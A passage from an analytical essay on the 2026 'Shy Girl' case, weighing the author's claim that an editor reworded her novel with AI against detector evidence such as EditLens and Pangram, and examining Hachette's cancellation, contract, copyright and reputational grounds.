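| *Sugar*, which someone else edited | Few signs | Few or many, depending on when she started | About as many as in *Shy Girl* |
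| The withdrawn novella, which the same person edited | Many signs | Probably many | About as many |
| Wildfire's bonus chapter and "Harold" | Few signs | Many signs | About as many |
| The draft that Ballard gave the editor | Much plainer wording | Much the same wording, or no such draft | Much the same wording |

The draft would be the best evidence, but Ballard hasn't published it. The next best is "Harold", because it is a separate story. Ballard might have imitated the edited style when she extended the novel, but she had less reason to do so in "Harold". Nobody seems to have published a count or a detector score for either piece of bonus material.

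If an editor put the signs there, the book should also have a human plot and machine wording, and chandlerks reached roughly that conclusion, though with little confidence. But the same combination would result if Ballard had given ChatGPT her own outline and asked for scenes. An editor starts from finished scenes, so the dialogue and small physical details should be human too. chandlerks found the dialogue "on the nose" and the characters' body language uninformative, even in the violent scenes, though an inexperienced novelist can also write flat dialogue. The essay's guess that Turtle alone grew from details somebody gave the program also fits drafting from notes better than editing.

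If the editor only reworded the text, the gaps in logic must be Ballard's. For example, the heroine's OCD is missing from the second half of the novel, and rewriting scenes in more poetic language wouldn't normally remove it.

The word "parts" is also hard to reconcile with Pangram's score of 78%. Unless Pangram wrongly flagged much human prose as AI writing, the editor must have put most of the book through the AI tool.

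### What is known about *Sugar*

Ballard argues that *Sugar* had a different editor and never drew these accusations. She says they began only after she used the new editor for the novella and early versions of *Shy Girl*.

This support is weaker than it seems, because most people who accused *Shy Girl* did so after a video with a million views showed them what to look for, and nobody made a comparable video about *Sugar*. After the accusation became well known, at least one Goodreads reader began to wonder about the earlier book too.

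No one appears to have counted the signs in *Sugar*. A count could weaken Ballard's account more than it could support it. If the book has many signs, the new editor can't be the main cause. Finding few would fit her account, but she could also have begun using an LLM herself between the two books.

### Comparing the two editions

Ballard wrote that the "formatting and editing issues" people were pointing out are not in the traditionally published edition. This is plausible if she meant typos and broken paragraphs, but it appears to be wrong if she meant the wording.

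After the cancellation, chandlerks bought a self-published paperback and then the Wildfire edition. In a quick comparison that didn't cover every page, chandlerks found that the Wildfire edition added a coda and a separate short story but changed the original text little, if at all. McIlroy also compared the editions and found that Wildfire had copyedited the book. Both findings can be true, because a reader flipping through could miss hundreds of changes to commas and spellings.

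The disputed prose therefore seems to have survived almost unchanged in Wildfire's edition. If an AI tool reworded the self-published text, Wildfire published the tool's wording too. That makes it harder to confine the problem to "early versions", as in the comment, or to the self-published edition, as in the email.

Ballard also had another chance to look at the text. Publishers normally ask authors to answer a copyeditor's questions and check the proofs, and readers had called the book AI-generated in June and July 2025, months before Wildfire published it. She may not have seen those reviews, and "only later realized" could mean as late as January 2026. But if she realized that late, she probably went through the text again without thinking the wording was someone else's.

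Detector scores don't help here, because nobody has published separate scores for the two editions. McIlroy wrote that he removed the bonus material before sending his file to Pangram. He later said he wasn't certain which edition the file was, though the bonus material suggests it was Wildfire's. Anyone with both texts in electronic form could use ordinary file-comparison software to list every changed word in a few minutes.

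### Whether software can tell editing from drafting

Older detectors classified text as either human or AI, so they were poor at handling a person's chapter that an LLM had polished, which is neither. Pangram's researchers and two university colleagues have since built a detector for such texts. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mixture. In one, a person writes a paragraph and an LLM writes the next, so there is a boundary to find. In the other, an LLM rewords what a person wrote, so every sentence has the person's idea in the LLM's words. Ballard's account describes the second kind.

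The researchers collected human reviews, news, web articles and Reddit stories from before 2022. They had three LLMs edit them, using a list of 303 instructions that ranged from fixing the grammar to rewriting everything. They also had the LLMs write a completely new counterpart to each text. Because they had both the original and the edited version, they could measure how far each edit had moved the text. The main measure, cosine distance, comes from turning each version into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then comparing the lists. They converted a distance d into a score:

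score = (d − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

A text counts as human and scores 0 if an edit moves it by less than 0.03, and it counts as fully AI-generated and scores 1 if the edit moves it by more than 0.15. A move of 0.09 scores 0.5. The researchers then trained an LLM to predict the score from the edited version alone, since a teacher or publisher rarely has the original.

The detectors had to sort texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated. F1 combines the share of AI-edited texts a detector found with the share of its "AI-edited" labels that were correct.

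| Detector | Texts sorted correctly | F1 for AI-edited text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram's earlier detector | 73.0% | 43.2 |
| GPTZero | 74.7% | 50.9 |
| EditLens | 90.2% | 86.8 |

EditLens did somewhat worse on emails, which it hadn't been trained on, and on text from an unfamiliar LLM. *EditLens* appeared at ICLR 2026, a major AI conference.

These results are impressive, but "fully AI-generated" in this system includes some text that a person wrote first. The researchers decided that an LLM can rewrite a document so heavily that it has in effect become AI-generated, and they set the upper limit accordingly. Pangram gives an example on its website, a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro that ChatGPT edited in several ways:

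| Instruction to ChatGPT | Score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean it up for a literary journal | 0.52 | Lightly edited |
| Make the language more vibrant | 0.79 | Moderately edited |
| Rewrite it in Ishiguro's style | 0.89 | Fully AI |

A person wrote every original. "More vibrant" is close to "more poetic", and an editor who asked for a whole new style could easily have pushed Ballard's chapters into the top category. The 303 instructions include requests to add similes, metaphors and sensory details. An LLM following one of these would add the kind of phrase that readers objected to in *Shy Girl*.

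A middling EditLens score is also ambiguous. Edits by human experts lowered the score of AI-generated text by an average of 0.33, so a chapter that Ballard wrote and an LLM polished could score about the same as one that an LLM wrote and Ballard polished.

An independent test suggests that AI-edited text is harder to tell from AI-generated text than from human text. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested two small versions of EditLens. The better version scored AI-edited text above human text in 97% of pairs, and AI-generated text above AI-edited text in 85%. The other version got 71% on the second comparison. Guessing would give 50% on either.

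Shan and colleagues did better on the second task, using 14 simple measurements, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, to tell AI-edited from AI-generated text 98% of the time. AI-generated passages used a much wider vocabulary than human ones, whereas AI-edited passages stayed close to their originals. This is compatible with the studies that found LLM fiction repetitive, because an LLM can vary its words within a passage and still overuse the same ones across passages.

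Editing most noticeably reduced the share of content words, such as nouns and adjectives. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that minimal LLM edits add adjectives and remove pronouns, which should raise that share. The two studies used different LLMs and instructions, so it would be unwise to judge *Shy Girl* by this measure alone. Shan and colleagues also used three openly available LLMs as editors, and one left a different pattern from the other two. The three did not include ChatGPT, the program people usually suspect in this case.

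Newer methods are better suited to this question. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates the amount of AI editing word by word. Its overall score hardly changes when one person edits another's writing, so an editor who made Ballard's prose more poetic by hand shouldn't raise it much. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes a detector that uses a text's logical structure as evidence of its creator and its style as evidence of its editor, and that outperformed 12 other methods. Nobody appears to have run either one on the novel.

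Pangram's score for the novel may contain some of this information. The company had built EditLens into its commercial detector by November 2025, two months before Spero scanned the book. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that paying customers see four categories, while free users see moderately AI-assisted text labeled "AI-generated". If Spero's 78% is based on the simpler labels, it could include text that a person wrote and an LLM moderately edited. Published accounts of the score don't give the breakdown. Pangram concedes that the boundaries between its categories are "more of an art than a science".

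Evidence that an LLM had drafted the scenes would count strongly against Ballard's account. Evidence of AI editing on a human draft would support her claim that the signs came from editing, but not that someone else did the editing, because she could have used the LLM herself.

### Whether Ballard would have noticed

One objection to the idea that an editor added the signs is that authors recognize their own prose. According to The Daily Dot, Reddit users argued that Ballard would surely have rejected such extreme changes. Michel reminded authors that they are responsible for the edits they accept. Foster, who is sympathetic, concedes that Ballard either accepted a heavily rewritten manuscript or didn't notice the rewriting.

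According to her comment, Ballard knew that the editor had changed a lot of the wording, and she went along with it. She says she didn't know that the editor may have used AI to do it. A friend had encouraged her to be more poetic, so she might well have been pleased with more ornate wording. Professional critics praised the same prose without suspecting AI, so it isn't strange that its author didn't suspect it either.

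It is harder to believe that Ballard didn't notice the scale of the changes. If an LLM reworded more than three-quarters of the book, almost every page would have been different. Editors usually return a manuscript with their changes marked so the author can accept or reject each one. Ballard may have accepted them all at once, and her regret about the final pass suggests she didn't check closely. If so, she published the novel without properly reading the final text.

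Ballard's lack of money explains why she relied on an amateur editor, and a broken laptop makes a careless final check more likely. Neither explains why the wording still seemed acceptable to her when Wildfire prepared its edition.

Foster replies that developmental editors, who work on a book's structure and sometimes rewrite its sentences, can change an author's voice considerably without anyone calling the book unoriginal. That is a fair point about where publishers should draw the line, but it doesn't make this account more likely to be true.

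chandlerks calls the story "the weakest defense imaginable", because Ballard neither stands behind the prose as her own nor presents AI as a tool she valued. This is a better argument about publicity than about truth. An innocent author whose editor secretly used ChatGPT would be stuck with exactly this defense. Some Reddit users also took Ballard's failure to name the editor as a sign that the story was false, but naming a private person to an audience that was already sending racial slurs could have done serious harm.

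Ballard's interviews are harder to reconcile with the claim that an editor was responsible. Michel notes that other people found the usual signs of LLM writing in them. An editor would have had no obvious reason to write her interview answers, so if ChatGPT wrote them, Ballard probably used it herself. That would make it somewhat more likely that she also used it on the novel. If she wrote the answers without help, they suggest that she naturally writes a bit like ChatGPT, which would weaken the case that AI was used in the novel at all.

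### The contract

Foster argues that current publishing contracts don't address freelancers who used AI before the publisher bought the book. This is Foster's best argument because it holds even if Ballard's account is false. Publishers such as Hachette ask authors to declare that their work is original and to disclose any use of AI, but an author who didn't know that a freelancer had used it could sign in good faith and still be wrong. Foster also says that nobody in the process asked Ballard about her editor.

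Foster doesn't quote Ballard's contract, so its exact terms are unknown. A promise that the work is original may also make the author responsible for other people's contributions, whether or not she knew about them. The missing question about editors is relevant to how much blame Ballard deserves, but not to who used the LLM.

### The threatened lawsuit

Ballard told the Times that she was pursuing legal action and, according to Foster, declined to elaborate because of it. Michel and The Washington Times don't say whom she meant to sue. Some later accounts say it was the editor. Taranto suggested different defendants, the people who had accused her.

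By early December 2026, nearly nine months later, no court filing by Ballard or fuller version of her account had come to public attention. She spoke to a newsletter writer in the weeks after the cancellation, but from those conversations the writer published only material about when the Times had contacted her.

The absence of a lawsuit is only slight evidence against Ballard. Suing is expensive, she had just lost her publisher, and people often settle such disputes privately or wait a year or more to file. A case against the editor would be informative because each side could demand the other's files and messages.

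Ballard wouldn't need a court to release her own records. Jerry Falade, the doctoral student who lost his book deal, at least listed the drafts, notes and messages that he said would support him, according to SmarterArticles. Ballard's account should be easier to document than Falade's, since it involves two people exchanging a manuscript. There should be a file she sent, a file she got back and probably some messages about making the prose more poetic. She may have lost her copies when her laptop broke, though she hasn't said so, and emailed attachments would normally survive.

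## What Hachette concluded, and on what grounds

The New York Times approached Hachette on March 18, 2026. The next day, the company said that Orbit would not publish *Shy Girl* in the United States and that it would discontinue the British edition. The book was also removed from Amazon and Hachette's websites, according to a news story reposted by Newswav.

Several accounts get the timing wrong. Foster dates the approach a day late, and the Authors Guild's guidance note for writers, *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, dates Hachette's announcement of its decision to the day of the approach. McIlroy wrote that Hachette halted publication soon after the Times story appeared, but the story itself reported the cancellation. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) dates the Reddit post and the YouTube video to March, which makes Hachette look much quicker to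 act than it was, since the video had been online for two months.

### What the company said

Hachette's public explanation consists of a few sentences from a spokeswoman. She told the Times that the decision followed "a thorough and lengthy review of the text" and that Hachette "remains committed to protecting original creative expression and storytelling". She added that the company requires original work and asks authors to disclose any use of AI.

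Landymore, in *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI*, quotes a statement to The Wall Street Journal that the American and British imprints had conducted a "lengthy investigation in recent weeks". The trade newsletter Publishers Lunch reported Hachette's claim that Orbit decided to cancel the book before the Times article came out (Somers, 2026, *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated*).

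Hachette hasn't published its method or a list of the signs it found, or said who or what it believes wrote the novel. In April the Authors Guild was still asking what evidence the Times had brought, what the review consisted of and whether Ballard had a chance to respond. Hachette doesn't appear to have answered in public.

The phrase "review of the text" suggests that people examined the book, but perhaps not Ballard's drafts or her messages to the editor. If so, even a long review couldn't have established who used an LLM.

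Journalists supplied the missing information in different ways. The more cautious accounts include a conference report by Cox and Gonzalez (2026), in *Data-driven vs. Data-informed*, and the *Novelists* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI.

| Source | Why Hachette dropped the book |
| --- | --- |
| The A.V. Club, main text | It concluded that large portions were AI-generated |
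| The A.V. Club, subheading | It concluded that large portions "were passed through an AI" |
| Somers, headline | The book was AI-generated |
| Michel | The author used LLMs to write it |
| Cavender | Fears that AI wrote large segments |
| Publishers Weekly | Strong suspicions of AI use |
| Cox and Gonzalez | Questions about the extent of AI use |
| AI Incident Database | It had investigated allegations of AI use |

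The A.V. Club credits its version to the Times, but the long passages of the Times report that other sites reproduced contain no such conclusion by Hachette. They describe Hachette's review separately from the newspaper's own analysis, which found patterns typical of AI. The A.V. Club probably merged the two. Its subheading and main text also make different claims, since Ballard's account is consistent with a book "passed through an AI" but not with an AI-generated one.

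Wall says, more accurately, that Hachette made no definitive statement, and adds that the withdrawal will look like confirmation of the charge even if it "simply reflects uncertainty". Hachette's decision is weak evidence of who wrote the book, because it would probably have dropped a human-written novel under this much suspicion too. The cancellation does suggest that Hachette had doubts, since a publisher sure that a person had written the book might have defended it.

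Hachette is also said to have concluded that AI was probably a "co-author" of the novel, but that wording is unconfirmed. The word isn't in the spokeswoman's quoted statements or in the press reports of the cancellation, and it is unclear who first used it. It may be a loose paraphrase of Spero's remark that the book was at least "very heavily A.I. assisted". Even if Hachette did use the word, it could mean that a program drafted scenes from Ballard's outline or that it reworded her finished chapters.

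### A lengthy review and a single day

Jezebel asked when this lengthy review took place, and why it didn't happen before the British edition went on sale. Foster treats the review as having lasted only the day between the Times's approach and the announcement.

Some evidence suggests that a review was already under way. The statement to the Journal gives a period, "recent weeks", and inventing a detail like that is riskier for a company than calling a review thorough. Hachette also had good reason to start in January, when the video was spreading and Ballard wrote publicly that an editor may have put parts of the book through an AI tool. The American publication date seems to have moved from April to May, possibly because Orbit wanted time to investigate. But publishers postpone books for many reasons, and nobody has reported when or why Orbit changed this date.

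The Times reported that Hachette stayed silent as the allegations built up in late January. It kept selling the British edition, and the novel stayed on its website until the day of the announcement.

The timing is also unlikely to be a coincidence. There were 44 working days from January 19, about when the video appeared, to March 19. If the review had been equally likely to end on any of them, there would be about a 2% chance that it ended the day after the Times approached Hachette. The approach almost certainly determined when Hachette announced its decision.

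The review may still have been real. Most likely, somebody at Hachette began looking into the book in January or February without reaching a decision, and the reporter's questions forced one. Hachette says Orbit decided before the article appeared, but that would be true on either reading. The article reported the cancellation, so Orbit must have decided first, even if only that morning.

An email from Hachette to Ballard in January or February asking about AI would settle the matter. Neither side has mentioned one.

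It is also hard to guess what the review could have relied on. David Shelley, who runs Hachette's American and British businesses, said in June that AI detectors are largely imperfect, so a decision based mainly on a detector would be hard to reconcile with his view. Hachette's editors could have reread the book, but the company had already acquired, copyedited and published it without noticing a problem, or at least without acting on one. If they did reread it, they would already have known from a YouTube video what to look for.

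### The contract

Hachette could have a case for ending the contract without knowing who used an LLM. The Authors Guild says standard publishing contracts include a warranty, a legally binding promise by the author that the text is original. The Guild says "original" here means created by a human, as in copyright law. If a book contains more than a minimal amount of AI-generated text and the author hasn't disclosed it, the publisher may be able to terminate the whole agreement.

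On this reading, Ballard's explanation might not have protected her contract. Her January comment could even have strengthened Hachette's position, because she said publicly that she couldn't be sure where some of the wording came from.

Without the text of Ballard's contract, the best guide to Hachette's rules is Hachette Book Group's *Author AI FAQ* (last updated March 20, 2025), which is meant for the American company's authors. Orbit bought its rights from Wildfire, so Ballard's contract was probably with the British company and may have been worded differently.

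Plagiarism Today describes Hachette's policy as barring most uses of AI by authors. The FAQ is more permissive than that. It does call it vital that authors' work is "not generated by AI technology", but it also accepts that some AI tools are useful and asks authors to give their editor a summary of any they used in creating the text. Some uses need no disclosure at all:

- brainstorming titles, characters or ideas for the book
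- research, if the author checks it and writes the resulting text
- spelling, grammar and vocabulary suggestions from Microsoft Word "or similar tools"

The last of these is close to what Ballard says happened. Word's Editor suggests different vocabulary, and so does ChatGPT when asked to make a paragraph more poetic. The FAQ doesn't specify how many suggestions an author can accept before the text stops being their own. But an edit that changed most of the sentences in a novel would be very hard to present as a grammar check.

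The disclosure rule may not have been in Ballard's contract either. In March 2025 the FAQ said the rule "will be" part of new contractual language. Hachette bought *Shy Girl* slightly before then or between then and the American announcement on July 30, so she could have signed the old wording or the new.

Jezebel argued that by blaming an editor, Ballard was in effect admitting that she had lied when Hachette asked about AI. That follows only if she already knew about the AI editing, which she denies. If she came to suspect it by January, she should have told Hachette then under the disclosure rule, but it isn't known whether she did.

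### Copyright

A publisher pays for the exclusive right to sell a text, and American law grants that right only for human work. The Authors Guild notes that federal courts and the US Copyright Office have consistently refused to protect machine-generated material. According to Miller's Book Review, this threatens publishers' whole business model, and Wall suspects it was a big part of the decision to drop *Shy Girl*.

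The risk is smaller for a mixed book than for one written entirely by a program. The Copyright Office will register a work that combines human and AI-generated material, but the applicant has to identify the AI material, which isn't protected. This is why Hachette wants a summary from the author. If an LLM wrote the sentences of *Shy Girl* from Ballard's plot, others might be free to copy many of them. If it reworded her finished draft, the text would probably keep much more of her own expression, and copyright would protect more of it. Without knowing which happened, Orbit couldn't have filled in the registration form with confidence.

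Copyright doesn't explain the British decision nearly as well. Wall points out that British law protects computer-generated works and treats the person who arranged for their creation as the author. Such works lack some protections, including the author's right to object to derogatory treatment. The government had consulted on changing the law but hadn't changed it when Wall wrote. Wildfire could therefore have kept selling the book with some legal protection, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Hachette dropped both editions on the same day, which suggests it also had a reason unrelated to American copyright.

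### Reputation

Rachel Noorda, the publishing researcher, told *Publishers Weekly* that limits on authors' use of AI tend to reflect a market position as much as an ethical principle. Noorda thinks Hachette became concerned about *Shy Girl* because readers and reviewers were objecting.

Hachette had more to lose than most publishers from promoting a novel that more than a million people had heard was written by ChatGPT. In January 2026 it had asked an American court to let it join a lawsuit accusing Google of training an LLM on copyrighted books. In an interview published three weeks after the cancellation, Shelley told Fortune that the technology companies' approach was "basically parasitic", and when asked whether Hachette would decide never to publish AI-written books, he said yes (Cassidy (2026), in *Who owns ideas in the AI age?*). The interview would have been very awkward to give if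 Orbit had still been promoting the novel.

Dropping the book also cost Hachette little. Even at £20 each, a high price for a paperback, the roughly 1,800 print copies sold in Britain would have brought in £36,000, while Hachette's parent company had revenues of more than €3 billion in 2025. The American edition might have earned much more, but probably not enough to justify months of questions about the book.

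Hachette had faced AI allegations before. The artist Robert Santora sued it over redesigned covers for Sandra Brown's novels, and Plagiarism Today found that the original complaint mentioned AI only once, as one way the company might have made the covers. Press coverage still focused on AI. Hachette said its own designers had made the covers, and a judge dismissed the case because Santora hadn't shown that the covers were substantially similar to his work.

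Some critics accused Hachette of hypocrisy because it uses AI itself. RealClearBooks' *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI* (2026) alleges that the company negotiated with Alighieria, a maker of AI editing software, and asks how that differs from what Ballard says her editor did. Alighieria's co-founder confirmed only that the two companies were in communication. The FAQ distinguishes permitted "operational" uses of AI, such as checking spelling and syntax or writing short marketing copy, from "creative" ones that replace an author's work, but it acknowledges that the line is difficult to draw. Using software to make a paragraph sound more poetic would presumably not be permitted, even if the same program also corrects syntax.

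Reputation is the only one of the three possible grounds that explains why Hachette acted in both countries and on that day. The contract probably allowed it to act. The spokeswoman mentioned originality and disclosure, which Landymore took as a sign that the company saw a breach of contract, but the spokeswoman didn't say that Ballard had broken a rule on either.

### Should Hachette have caught it?

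Most critics blamed Hachette at least as much as Ballard. Jezebel could see only two explanations, that Hachette's vetting was negligent or that the company hoped readers wouldn't notice. An expert quoted in Risk Management Magazine's *Recent Publishing Controversy Highlights Companies' Need for AI Use Policies* said many professionals should have flagged the AI use before it came to a "witch hunt". Publishers Weekly quotes McIlroy as writing that it "strains credulity" to think nobody at Hachette connected with the book knew about the online discussion, since online chatter is the main reason for a publisher to buy a self-published book.

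McIlroy's argument is much stronger for 2026 than for 2025. When Wildfire published the novel in November 2025, the only known accusations were two brief Goodreads remarks from that summer. An editor reading online comments about the book would have found mostly praise and complaints about typos. By the middle of January, Hachette had a video with a very large audience, a long Reddit thread and the author's own comment about AI, but it took two more months to act.

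Missing the signs in 2025 isn't necessarily negligent either. Professional critics praised the same prose, and a pattern is much easier to see after somebody has pointed it out. Failing to ask simple questions is harder to excuse. An editor buying a self-published novel could ask who had edited it and request an early draft. That would take one email and wouldn't require anyone to recognize ChatGPT's style. Jennifer Weltz, a literary agent, told Publishers Weekly that the downfall here was a lack of communication and transparency.

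Hachette Book Group's FAQ lists identifying AI-generated manuscripts among the uses of AI it may adopt. But it describes this as a way to sort through large numbers of poor submissions, and a self-published book with thousands of admirers might never have gone through such a filter.

McIlroy also thought Hachette had thrown Ballard "under the bus" without giving her a chance to defend herself publicly. This is compatible with the complaint about vetting, because Hachette may have trusted the book too readily in 2025 and still dropped Ballard too abruptly in 2026.

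### Policy since the cancellation

Hachette hasn't announced any change to its rules. In June 2026 the author FAQ still carried its date of March 2025.

That month Shelley was asked at the US Book Show, an industry conference, how publishers should deal with AI-generated manuscripts. He didn't mention *Shy Girl*. *US Book Show Sessions on AI, Growth* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that he said Hachette has no systematic way to check for AI authorship, and that authors worry about having their work fed into detectors. He also didn't want to encourage a "culture of suspicion or disbelief of authors", and pointed to the company's contractual policy. Dominique Raccah, who runs the publisher Sourcebooks, told the same panel that she didn't find detectors reliable either.

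In *US Book Show Warns Against AI Witch Hunt*, Holloway cites the commentator Mark Williams, who imagined what might have happened if a detector had wrongly flagged as AI-written a crime novel that Shelley came across by the unknown Robert Galbraith, who turned out to be J.K. Rowling.

Penguin Random House said it had trained editors to agree with each author on limits to AI use. It was the only one of the five biggest publishers to answer Publishers Weekly after the cancellation.

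Plagiarism Today argued in July that Hachette needed to work out how this had happened and build systems to prevent it. Shelley's answer in June leaves the company relying mainly on authors' promises and disclosures. That can deter an author who knows an LLM wrote part of a book, but it wouldn't catch the situation Ballard describes, in which the author signs without knowing.
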